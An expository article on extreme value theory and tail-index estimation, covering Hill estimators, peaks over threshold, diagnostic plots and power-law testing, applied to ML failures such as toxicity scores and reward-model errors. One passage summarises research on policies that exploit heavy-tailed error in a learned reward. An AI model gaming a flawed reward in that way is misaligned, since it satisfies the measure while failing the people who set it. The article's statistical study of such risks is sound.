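# Tail-index estimation and extreme value theory applied to machine learning failures

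## What does it mean to say that machine learning failures have a heavy tail?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that models the rarest and largest values of a quantity. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, and insurers use it to price losses larger than any they have paid. Machine learning systems also fail rarely and sometimes badly, so researchers have applied the same mathematics to toxic outputs of language models, errors in learned reward functions, near-collisions on the road and records of AI incidents. Much of this work depends on the claim that the failures are "heavy-tailed", which loosely means that failures far worse than any yet seen remain fairly likely.

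The claim needs a number to be about. Severity is a measure of how bad one failure is, such as a toxicity score, a sum of money or a count of deaths. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asks only that it be a real number and that higher mean worse. The survival function S(x) is then the probability that the severity of a failure exceeds x, and the tail is the stretch of that function where x is large. Under a power law,

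S(x) ≈ c · x^(−α)

where c is a constant and α is the tail index. Doubling the severity divides the probability by 2^α, however large the severity already was, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Extreme value theory mostly works with the shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α for a power law and so grows as the tail gets heavier. It also covers tails that are not power laws: ξ is 0 for exponential-type tails and negative for many tails that have an upper limit. Analysts estimate α or ξ from the largest observations in a sample.

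Real distributions seldom follow a power law exactly. The precise condition, called regular variation, is that S(x) = x^(−α) · L(x), where L changes so slowly that L(tx)/L(x) tends to 1 for every fixed t > 0 as x grows. For example, L can be a constant or a logarithm.

The tail index α determines which moments of failure severity are finite. The k-th moment is the expected value of the severity's k-th power. For a power-law tail, it is finite when k is below α and infinite when k is above α, and for an exact power law it is also infinite at k = α. An exact power law therefore has an infinite mean when α is 1 or less (ξ of 1 or more) and an infinite variance when α is 2 or less (ξ of 1/2 or more). Any sample has a finite average, but when the mean is infinite, that average never settles as the sample grows because new record failures keep pushing it up. When α is between 1 and 2, the average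 settles slowly but the sample variance does not, so the usual error bars around average harm are not justified.

Suppose one failure in a hundred exceeds a certain severity. Under a power law with α = 1.5, the share of those failures that are at least ten times as severe as that threshold is 10^(−1.5), or about 1 in 32. Under an exponential distribution, S(x) = e^(−x/s), the threshold is about 4.6s, and the probability falls by a factor of a hundred with each further 4.6s. Reaching ten times the threshold takes nine such steps, so the share is 1 in 10^18. Under a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the severity follows a bell curve, the share lies between these two and depends on the distribution's spread.

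| Distribution of severity | Share of the worst 1% at least 10 times beyond the 1% level | Share at least 100 times beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^198 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation of the logarithm 1 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 4.8 billion |
| Log-normal, standard deviation of the logarithm 2 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 |

The wider log-normal is hard to tell from the power law at ten times the threshold. At a hundred times the threshold, it gives one-fifth the probability that the power law does.

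### The two limit theorems

The table assumes a formula for the whole distribution, and nobody has one for AI failures. Extreme value theory partly avoids this problem because, under fairly weak conditions, the far tail of a distribution takes one of a few shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum Mₙ of n independent observations from the same distribution. Suppose that constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ exist such that the rescaled maximum (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ converges, as n grows, to a limiting distribution that is not just a single point. Then that limit, up to a shift and a stretch, has to be

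G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), for 1 + ξx > 0

with G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ = 0. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, zero gives the Gumbel, and a negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull. Many authors drop the word "reversed", which invites confusion with the ordinary Weibull distribution of reliability engineering. The ordinary Weibull has no upper limit and belongs to the Gumbel class.

Each family can be derived with a short calculation. For an exponential severity with mean 1, the probability that Mₙ is at most x + ln n is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to the Gumbel form exp(−e^(−x)). For the power law S(x) = x^(−α), the probability that Mₙ is at most n^(1/α) · x is (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−x^(−α)), a Fréchet distribution. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the gap between the maximum and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the limit is a reversed Weibull. *Stein's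 Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) includes these cases among its worked examples. With a thousand times as many cases, the typical worst case rises by about 6.9 times the mean severity under the exponential and grows by a factor of 100 under a power law with α = 1.5.

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. The log-Cauchy distribution has none, because its survival function falls only as the reciprocal of a logarithm. Such exceptions are rare in practice. *Characterization of valid auxiliary functions for representations of extreme value distributions* (Seifert, 2023) quotes a textbook judgement that essentially all the common continuous distributions of statistics and actuarial science satisfy the condition for a limit to exist. The familiar distributions are classified as follows.

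| Family of the maximum | ξ | Common distributions in the class | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | above 0 | Pareto, Cauchy, Student's t, log-gamma | Power law, no upper limit |
| Gumbel | 0 | Exponential, normal, gamma, log-normal, ordinary Weibull | Falls faster than any power |
| Reversed Weibull | below 0 | Uniform, beta | Ends at an upper limit |

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns exceedances, the observations above a high threshold u, and their excesses, the amounts by which they pass it. In the form given by Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, mild conditions ensure that a positive scale σᵤ exists for each threshold such that, as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution,

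P((Y − u)/σᵤ > x, given Y > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ), for x > 0 and 1 + ξx > 0

with the limit e^(−x) when ξ = 0. For a high enough threshold, then, the excess y approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), whose survival function is (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ). The conditions are the same as for maxima. Pickands showed in 1975, as Bingham and Ostaszewski (2020), in *Extremes and regular variation*, recount, that excesses have a GPD limit exactly when maxima have the corresponding extreme value limit, with the same ξ.

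For an exact power law, the GPD approximation is exact at every threshold u. The excess over u exceeds y with probability (1 + y/u)^(−α), which is a GPD with ξ = 1/α and σᵤ = u/α. The mean excess of a GPD is σᵤ/(1 − ξ), which is finite only when ξ is below 1. For a power law with α = 1.5, the mean excess is 2u, so the average failure beyond any threshold is three times as severe as the threshold. When ξ is negative, the GPD has a maximum severity of u + σᵤ/|ξ|.

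The theorems lead to two standard methods. Block maxima fits the three-family formula to the largest value in each block of data, such as each year, and peaks over threshold fits a GPD to the excesses. Both rely on a limit, so the ξ that fits at a finite threshold can differ from the limiting value. Normal data have ξ = 0 in the limit, but Belzile and Davison note that convergence is so slow that the shape parameter is negative for practical purposes. They also describe a refinement that replaces ξ with a local value at the threshold, the slope of the reciprocal hazard function (the probability of exceeding x divided by the density at x). For log-normal data the limit is also 0, but the local value is positive at practical thresholds. For the wider log-normal in the first table, it is about 0.62 at the one-in-a-hundred level and still about 0.36 at the one-in-a-million level. An analyst who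 fitted a GPD around the one-in-a-hundred level could easily report a power law with α near 1.6.

### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

A distribution is heavy-tailed in the broad sense if its survival function S(x) decays more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · S(x) tends to infinity for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a study of training against a flawed learned reward, uses this definition. A distribution is heavy-tailed in the narrow sense if it has a power-law tail, with ξ above 0 and infinite higher moments. Zhou uses "heavy" this way. The log-normal is heavy-tailed only in the broad sense, because all its moments are finite and its ξ is 0. Seifert lists it as "mildly heavy-tailed" within the Gumbel class.

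Other definitions fall between these two. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) describes nested classes in which every regularly varying distribution is subexponential, every subexponential one is long-tailed, and every long-tailed one is heavy-tailed. If two independent losses from a subexponential distribution add up to a very large total, one of them probably accounts for nearly all of it, which is what most people picture when they hear "heavy tail". The log-normal has this property too, so a single loss can dominate a total even when the distribution has no power-law tail.

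What a result implies depends on which sense of "heavy-tailed" is meant. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward a model earns before training is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some trained policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence. Their proof requires the reward to be heavy-tailed only in the broad sense. Log-normal rewards meet that requirement but have ξ = 0, so an estimate of ξ near 0 would not rule the problem out. An argument that the expected harm of AI failures is infinite needs ξ of at least 1, which evidence of heavy tails in the broad sense does not establish.

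The term is also used more loosely. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "long-tail" to describe a histogram of toxicity scores for text from GPT-2, an early language model, in which most scores are near 0 and 4.2% exceed 0.5. This is a fair description of a skewed histogram, but a score that cannot exceed 1 is light-tailed under either definition, as is any quantity with an upper limit. Strictly, the rewards from any reward model with a finite context window are also light-tailed, because the model can receive only finitely many inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution models it well over its range. That seems the sensible way to read most empirical claims of heavy tails, provided they state the range.

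### Which quantity has the tail

Researchers studying failures have analysed several kinds of quantity, one of which is the score of a single output. Zhou took one completion per prompt from each of four open-weight language models, on 30,000 prompts, and scored each completion's toxicity between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that reward models assign to sampled text.

Other work scores inputs, for example with an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, a number from a detector that indicates how unlike the training data an input is. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026) treats the related problem of anomaly detection as an application of extreme value theory. For language models, the quantity studied can be the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed query makes the model produce a specified behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language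 Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n deployment queries has an elicitation probability above τ as 1 − p^n, where p is the share of queries at or below τ. If one query in 10,000 lies above τ, the chance of at least one such query in a batch of 10,000 is 63%. RARETRAP, the method of *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), instead estimates the probability of a severe behaviour across a reference distribution of prompts.

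Another kind measures near misses, such as the number of seconds left before two vehicles would have collided. Here, smaller values are more dangerous. The last kind is harm per incident, measured in deaths, injuries or money.

A finding about the tail of one kind of failure measurement does not carry over to another. Elicitation probabilities and toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, while the money lost in one incident has no comparable upper limit. Benchmark prompts, user queries and incidents that somebody noticed and reported also come from different populations.

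Even if a score perfectly determined the harm it stands for, the two could have different tails, because ξ depends on the scale of measurement. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) shows that the logarithm of a power-law quantity has ξ = 0. Conversely, exponentiating a light-tailed quantity can produce a heavy tail. Suppose a badness score is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the harm is e raised to the score. The harm exceeds h when the score exceeds ln h, which has probability 1/h. The score has a light tail and every moment finite, but the harm has α = 1 and an infinite mean. Nobody has measured the function that links a classifier's score to harm in the world, so we cannot infer the tail of the harms from the tail of the scores.

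A measured quantity can have a different tail from the quantity of interest even when both are on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues care about the error in a reward model, but they can sample only the reward, which is the sum of the true value and the error. They take light-tailed rewards as a strong indication of light-tailed error. They acknowledge that two heavy-tailed parts can have a light-tailed sum, but they consider this unusual and do not expect it in practice.

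## How is a tail index estimated from data?

To estimate a tail index, an analyst decides which observations belong to the tail and fits a formula only to those. Most methods sort the n observed severities from largest to smallest and keep the top k. The best-known method is the simplest because it assumes a power law.

### The Hill estimator

*A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution* (Hill, 1975) proposed assuming a formula only for the part of the distribution being studied. For a power law, the assumption is that S(x) = c · x^(−α) for every x above some threshold u. A severity above u then exceeds x with probability (x/u)^(−α), and its density is α · u^α · x^(−α−1).

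Maximum likelihood chooses the α that gives the observed data the highest probability density. For k independent severities x₁, …, x_k above u, the logarithm of their joint density is

k · ln α + k · α · ln u − (α + 1) · Σ ln xᵢ

The derivative with respect to α is k/α − Σ ln(xᵢ/u). Setting it to zero gives the Hill estimator:

ξ̂ = 1/α̂ = (1/k) · Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

Under a power law, ln(X/u) for values X above a threshold u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α = ξ, so the estimate of ξ is the average of ln(X/u) over those values. Nobody knows in advance where the power law begins, so analysts usually keep the k largest observations and set u to the next largest.

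Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of 20.

| Loss | Loss ÷ 20 | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.609 |
| 60 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 0.223 |

The logarithms add up to 4.030, so ξ̂ is 4.030/5, or about 0.81, and α̂ is about 1.24. If we drop the loss of 100, the sum falls to 2.420, ξ̂ becomes 2.420/4, or about 0.61, and α̂ rises to about 1.65. The fitted share of exceedances above 2,000 is about 1 in 300 with all five losses and about 1 in 2,000 without the loss of 100.

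The Hill estimator works only when the true ξ is above 0. Every exceedance is larger than u, so every logarithm in the average is positive and the estimate is always positive. A positive estimate is therefore not evidence of a power law. For example, exponential data have ξ = 0, but with the threshold at their 99th percentile, the Hill estimate averages about 0.18, which an analyst would read as a power law with α near 5.5.

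The estimate also depends on where the severity scale has its zero, as Belzile and Davison point out. Adding 20 to every loss and to the threshold leaves the gaps between the losses unchanged but lowers ξ̂ from 0.81 to 0.51. This is a problem for quantities with no natural zero, such as reward model scores. To address it, Aban and Meerschaert fit a shifted power law, c · (x − s)^(−α), and estimate the shift s along with α.

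### Estimators for tails of any sign

Some estimators allow ξ to be positive, zero or negative. The moment estimator starts from the Hill estimate, M₁, and adds a correction based on M₂, the average of the squared log ratios:

ξ̂ = M₁ + 1 − 1/(2 · (1 − M₁²/M₂))

Under an exact power law, the log ratios are exponentially distributed, so M₂ is on average twice M₁² and the correction is close to zero. If the log ratios are less spread out than that, the correction is negative and lowers the estimate. For the five losses, M₁ is 0.806 and M₂ is 0.898, which gives an estimate of 0.00.

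Pickands's estimator uses the gaps between three of the sorted observations. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, set out to estimate the probabilities of very large future observations. When the tail probability halves repeatedly, the gap between successive levels grows by a factor of 2^ξ each time. Writing X₁ for the largest observation, X₂ for the next and so on, this gives

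ξ̂ = log₂((X_m − X_2m)/(X_2m − X_4m))

With m = 1, the formula uses the losses of 100, 60 and 30. The ratio of the gaps is 40/30, so ξ̂ is about 0.42. The same few losses have now produced estimates of 0.81, 0.42 and 0.00, which correspond to a tail with infinite variance, a tail with finite variance and no power law.

### Peaks over threshold

Peaks over threshold also allows any sign of ξ. Once the analyst has chosen u and has k excesses y₁, …, y_k, maximum likelihood finds the GPD parameters σ and ξ that maximise

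−k · ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

No formula gives the maximum likelihood estimates of the GPD's ξ and σ directly, so a computer has to search for them. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (Belzile, Dutang and colleagues, 2022) recommends reducing the search to one number, θ = ξ/σ. For any fixed θ, the best ξ is the average of ln(1 + θyᵢ), and σ is then ξ/θ. The computer tries values of θ and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. If we fix θ at 1/u, then 1 + θyᵢ equals xᵢ/u and the average is the Hill estimate. The Hill estimator is thus a GPD fit with the scale forced to equal u · ξ. Belzile and Davison note that this restriction gives it a smaller variance than the full GPD fit in large samples.

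The likelihood has no upper bound when ξ is below −1, so the search for its maximum can fail. Belzile and colleagues advise restricting the search to ξ of at least −1 and checking whether the estimate lies on that boundary. The estimate for the five losses does. Their excesses are 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5, and within that range the likelihood is highest at ξ = −1 and σ = 80, which is a uniform distribution ending at 100, the largest loss in the sample. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 or so exceedances for any fit.

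Software can give unreliable estimates when there are few exceedances. Belzile and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 400 values from a gamma distribution, set the threshold at its 95th percentile, and fitted the 20 or so exceedances in each sample with several R packages. Many packages returned estimates below −1. One package often failed when ξ was negative, so the estimates it did return were too high on average and made the tails look heavier than they were. Belzile and colleagues advise users to check that the gradient of the likelihood is zero at the reported estimate.

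The fitted GPD can then estimate levels beyond the data. About k/n of all cases exceed u, so the probability that a case exceeds x is approximately

(k/n) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for x gives the level that a case exceeds once in N cases on average:

x_N = u + (σ/ξ) · ((N · k/n)^ξ − 1)

When ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ · ln(N · k/n), where N · k/n is the expected number of exceedances in N cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test cases exceed a threshold of 20 and the fitted scale σ is 10. The table gives the levels for four values of ξ.

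| Fitted ξ | Level exceeded once in 10,000 cases | Level exceeded once in 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 50 | 62 |
| 0 | 66 | 112 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 2,000 |

The highest and lowest levels differ by a factor of 4 at the edge of the data and by a factor of 32 at a hundred times the sample size. A small error in ξ therefore matters much more for a forecast than for a description of the data.

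With the Hill estimator, the formula shortens to x_N = u · (N · k/n)^ξ̂, which Weissman published in 1978. If the five losses are the worst of 100 cases, this gives a one-in-a-thousand loss of about 470, or about 190 if the loss of 100 is left out.

Errors in σ and ξ partly cancel in the estimated level. Belzile and Davison fitted 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padova, recorded from 1878 to 2016, at many thresholds. The maximum-likelihood estimates of ξ varied a good deal from threshold to threshold, while the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant. Estimates from Weissman's formula rose steadily as more of the data was included. But a 100-year level lies within a record of 139 summers, and errors in ξ can distort the estimate more when the forecast goes well beyond the data.

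### Block maxima

For block maxima, the analyst splits the n observations into k blocks of r each and fits the three-family distribution, known as the generalized extreme value distribution, to the k maxima, with a location b and a scale a added:

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − b)/a)^(−1/ξ))

Maximum likelihood can estimate all three parameters. Another common method, probability-weighted moments, averages the sorted maxima with weights that depend on rank and finds the parameters that reproduce those averages. The level exceeded once in N cases is then approximately b + (a/ξ) · ((N/r)^ξ − 1).

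Block maxima looks wasteful. Ferreira and de Haan (2013) observe in *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* that it misses some high observations and may keep some lower ones. If the losses of 100 and 60 fell in the same month, the monthly maxima would omit the 60 but include a loss far below 20 from a quiet month. Peaks over threshold would keep both large losses and ignore the quiet month.

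In theory, neither block maxima nor peaks over threshold is always better. Bücher and Zhou (2018) show this with two cases in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*. If the data follow an exact Pareto distribution, every observation can go into a GPD fit, and if they follow an exact Fréchet distribution, every observation can serve as its own block. When both methods approach their limits at the same rate and use the same k, block maxima has the smaller variance and peaks over threshold has the smaller bias.

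Ferreira and de Haan compared block maxima and peaks over threshold using probability-weighted moments, with the best k for each. Block maxima had the lower error over a wide range of cases, and peaks over threshold could do better only when ξ was above about 0.2. Bücher and Zhou report the opposite result with maximum likelihood, and peaks over threshold with maximum likelihood had the lowest error of the four combinations of method and estimator. These comparisons cover only ξ below 1/2, so they do not show which method is better for tails with infinite variance.

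The choice between block maxima and peaks over threshold often depends on the data. Someone who has stored only the worst output from each batch of tests has to use block maxima. Clusters of large values, such as several failures in one conversation, also affect the choice. Bücher and Zhou recommend peaks over threshold for estimating the level that one case in N exceeds, and block maxima for estimating the level that the worst case in a block exceeds once in a given number of blocks. Using either method for the other purpose requires an extra estimate of how strongly the extremes cluster.

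Block size is hard to choose because the maxima of short blocks may still be far from the limiting distribution, while long blocks leave few maxima to fit. *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025) applies the Hill estimator to the largest block maxima, so the blocks don't have to be long enough for their maxima to follow the limiting distribution.

### Choosing how much of the data to use

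The Hill and GPD methods require the analyst to choose k or, equivalently, u. A low threshold biases the estimate by including observations from outside the tail, while a high threshold makes it noisy because few observations remain.

We can measure the two errors on a distribution whose tail is known. Let S(x) = (1 + x)^(−1.5) for x above 0. Its tail index is 1.5, so the true ξ is 0.667, and its mean is 2. The table shows approximately how the Hill estimator behaves on samples of 10,000 from this distribution.

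| Observations kept, k | Average estimate of ξ | Bias | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.67 | less than 0.01 | 0.21 |

With k = 5,000, the estimate is very precise but wrong, and it implies an infinite mean for a distribution whose mean is 2.

*Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* derives the best compromise between bias and variance for tails of the form c · x^(−α) · (1 + d · x^(−β)), where d and β describe the departure from an exact power law. The bias of the Hill estimate shrinks in proportion to u^(−β), while its variance is about ξ²/k. Minimising the squared bias plus the variance gives a best threshold that grows in proportion to n^(1/(α + 2β)). In the example, where β is 1, the best k is about 250 for 10,000 observations (2.5%) and about 3,600 for a million (0.36%). Belzile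 and Davison therefore reject rules that always keep a fixed share of the data, such as the top 5%.

The same derivation shows that the bias of a GPD fit contains a factor of 1 − β, which is zero in this example. The example distribution is itself a GPD, so the GPD formula fits at every threshold and the fit could use all 10,000 observations. It would therefore do better than the Hill estimator here. The Hill estimator would do better for a distribution that is close to an exact power law with no shift.

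The formula for the best threshold depends on c, d and β, which the analyst does not know, and Belzile and Davison consider this second-order behaviour extremely difficult to estimate. Their review covers more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold, including goodness-of-fit tests and models that extend the GPD below the threshold. Some procedures estimate the best k from the data, for example by resampling. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, point out that these procedures require arbitrary choices, such as the size of the resamples, which affect the estimate in finite samples. Aban and Meerschaert's working rule is to take k as large as possible while the largest observations still follow the fitted tail formula. Analysts usually judge the fit from plots.

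### Reading the diagnostic plots

Three plots are in common use. Each shows the result of a calculation repeated over many thresholds, and the analyst looks for the range where the result behaves as the theory predicts.

| Plot | What the analyst draws | Sound fit | Unsound fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill plot | Hill estimate against k | Jagged at small k, then a level stretch | A steady drift with no level stretch |
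| Mean-excess plot | Average excess over v against v | A straight line above the chosen threshold | A line that keeps bending |
| Threshold-stability plot | GPD estimate of ξ against the threshold, with error bars | Level, within the error bars, above the chosen threshold | A trend larger than the error bars |

**Hill plot.** For the five losses, with 20 as the sixth largest, the Hill estimates for k = 1 to 5 are 0.51, 0.66, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.81. With so few points, the two equal values are a coincidence rather than the start of a stable region. Real plots cover hundreds or thousands of values of k, and Bücher and Zhou describe the usual practice as reading ξ from the first stable region.

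Drees and colleagues drew the plot for 5,000 observations from an exact Pareto distribution with ξ = 1, and it settled close to 1 at large k. A plot of large Danish fire-insurance claims was also clear. But for 5,000 observations from a stable distribution with ξ = 5, which also has a power-law tail, they wrote that one "would have to be paranormal" to read the true value from the plot. Their theory explains the difficulty. When the tail isn't exactly Pareto, the middle of the plot is roughly the true ξ plus a smooth drift and some noise, so we should expect drift even when the tail is a power law.

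Drees and colleagues recommend drawing the ordinary Hill plot and a second version, the altHill plot, which puts k on a logarithmic scale. This gives more room to small k, where the bias is small. The altHill plot showed the true value more clearly for the stable distribution and for a Pareto distribution with a logarithmic distortion, but the ordinary plot is better for exact Pareto data. Both plots are useful because an analyst does not know which case applies.

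The Hill plot does not test whether a power law is the right model. *Inference about the tail of a Distribution. Improvement on the Hill Estimator* (Nuyts, 2010) lists cases where the Hill estimator gives bad results, including distributions that fall slowly and data restricted to a limited range by an external cut. Many severity scores for AI outputs have an upper limit, so the second case can apply to them.

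**Mean-excess plot.** For each threshold v, the analyst averages the excesses over v. If a GPD with ξ below 1 holds above u, the average excess over any higher threshold v is

(σᵤ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ)

The average excess above v is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line rises for a power-law tail, is flat for an exponential tail and falls when the tail has an upper limit. A slope of 2 corresponds to ξ = 2/3, or α = 1.5. For the five losses, the average excess is 31 above 20, 32.5 above 25, 36.7 above 30 and 40 above 40. The slope from the first point to the last is 0.45, which gives an estimate of ξ of about 0.45/1.45, or 0.31.

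The points at the far right of the mean excess plot are averages of only a few observations, so a single large value can move them a long way. For log-normal data, the line rises but gradually flattens, and a short stretch of it can look straight. If ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite, so the slope no longer measures ξ.

**Threshold-stability plot.** If a GPD fits above u, then a GPD with the same ξ also fits above any higher threshold v, with scale σᵥ = σᵤ + ξ(v − u). The analyst therefore fits a GPD at each of many thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ, often with a second plot of the adjusted scale σᵥ − ξv, which should also stay constant. The analyst usually chooses the lowest threshold above which both are stable. Extrapolation beyond the largest observation also relies on this property, because it assumes that the same ξ holds there.

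Reading the plot takes judgement. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) shows stability plots for ocean wave heights in which the estimates appear to settle at around the 70th percentile. Someone could argue for a lower threshold, which would reduce the variance but add some bias, and the plots offer no objective way to decide. In *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023), a threshold of 108 years appears reasonable for the ages of Japanese centenarians, but a formal test on the same data is compatible with a constant ξ from age 100.

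Neighbouring thresholds also share most of their exceedances, so their estimates are strongly correlated, as Belzile and Davison note. A smooth, level stretch of estimates is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates. A stretch across which k changes several-fold is more convincing than a narrow one.

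## Why do tail and power-law fits so often mislead?

A positive Hill estimate is not evidence of a power law, because the estimate is positive for any sample. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that, once the threshold is fixed, the estimate depends on the data only through their geometric mean. The five example losses gave an α of about 1.24, and five identical losses of 44.8 would give the same α. Evidence for a power law therefore has to come from elsewhere, usually a plot, a test or a comparison with a rival distribution.

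### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

Under a power law, ln S(x) = ln c − α · ln x, so the survival function is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Analysts have often drawn such a plot, fitted a line by least squares (the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps) and read α off the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, trace the habit back to Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. They tried it on 10,000 simulated values from an exact power law with α = 1.5. (They quote the exponent of the density, which is one larger than α. The figures here are converted.)

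| Method | Estimate of α | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on a histogram with equal bins | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Least squares on a histogram with widening bins | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Least squares on the survival function, without bins | 1.487 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.50 | 0.02 |

Both histogram fits imply an infinite mean for a distribution whose mean is 3. The fit to the survival function comes close, but it is off by about 40 times its stated error. That stated error is too small because the regression formula treats neighbouring points on the survival curve as independent, when they share most of their observations. The fitted line is also not forced to equal 1 at the threshold, as a survival function must.

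A straight line on log-log axes is also weak evidence of a power law. For example, a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 looks nearly straight between the level that one value in 10 exceeds and the level that one in 10,000 exceeds. Severity grows 130-fold over that range, and the best straight-line fit to the true survival function has a slope of −1.4 and accounts for about 99% of the variation. An analyst could easily report a power law with α = 1.4. But the local slope steepens from −0.9 to −2.0 over the range, and at ten times the higher level the line overstates the probability of exceeding it about tenfold.

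Noise in real data makes the curve harder to see. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. *Pacemaker translocations and power laws in 2D stem cell-derived cardiomyocyte cultures* reports a similar problem with the lengths of quiet periods in cultured heart cells. A regression on logarithmic axes had an R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) of 0.955, yet a Weibull distribution described the data far better than a power law did. A low R² can count against a power law, but Clauset and colleagues note that R² is rarely low, whatever the true distribution is.

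### The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman procedure

Clauset and colleagues proposed a replacement in three steps, which many fields have since adopted.

The first step fits the power law. For each candidate threshold, the analyst computes α from the values above it by maximum likelihood, which for continuous data is the Hill estimator. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance then measures the misfit. It is the largest vertical gap between the fitted survival function and the observed one:

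D = max |S_data(x) − S_fit(x)|, over x above the threshold

The procedure keeps the threshold with the smallest D. D grows when the threshold is too low, because of bias, and when it is too high, because of noise.

The second step tests whether D is larger than chance would produce. The computer generates a few thousand artificial data sets of the original size. It draws each value from the fitted power law with probability k/n, the share of real observations above the threshold, and otherwise picks at random from the real observations below the threshold. It then repeats the fit on every artificial set, including the search for a threshold. The p-value is the share of artificial sets whose D exceeds the real one. Clauset and colleagues rule out the power law when p is 0.1 or less. A larger p means only that the test has not ruled it out. With 100 observations or fewer, their test usually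 failed to rule out a power law even for simulated log-normal and exponential samples.

The third step compares the power law with rivals fitted to the same tail, such as the log-normal, the exponential and a power law with an exponential cut-off. The log-likelihood ratio is

R = Σ ln(p₁(xᵢ)/p₂(xᵢ))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two fitted densities. A positive R favours the power law. Because R fluctuates from sample to sample, a test due to Vuong compares it with its own standard deviation, and the sign counts only if R is too large to be a fluctuation around zero. Otherwise the comparison is inconclusive.

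Applied to deaths in 9,101 terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006, the procedure put the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths in the tail and estimated α at 1.4. The p-value was 0.68, so the test did not reject the power law. The likelihood ratio slightly favored the log-normal, but the difference was far too small to choose between them, even with almost four decades of records. The choice matters because the fitted power law has infinite variance and the log-normal has finite variance.

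Clauset and colleagues ran the procedure on 24 data sets that researchers had at some time claimed were power laws.

| Outcome | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Power law ruled out | 7, including earthquakes, forest fires and personal wealth |
| Not ruled out, but a power law with a cut-off fits better | 6, including solar flares and telephone calls |
| Not ruled out, and other distributions are also plausible | 10, including wars, blackouts and terrorist attacks |
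| Convincing power law | 1, word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |

Of the 24 data sets, 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test, but only one, the word counts, strongly supported the power law. Even there, the likelihood ratio against the log-normal was inconclusive. The test ruled out the log-normal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law failed there too. Clauset and colleagues conclude that the two distributions are so close over realistic ranges that only an extremely large sample could tell them apart. This hardly matters to a network engineer who needs to know only that large files are common, but it matters a great deal for extrapolation, because distributions that agree across the data can differ enormously beyond it.

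### Why two careful methods disagreed about networks

The most public dispute over power laws concerns networks. Network scientists call a network scale-free if the degrees of its nodes (the number of links each has) follow a power law, and for two decades they reported such networks almost everywhere. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied the three-step procedure to 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. They found the strongest grade of evidence for scale-free structure in 4% of the networks and no evidence, direct or indirect, in 49%. In 88%, the log-normal fitted at least as well as the power law.

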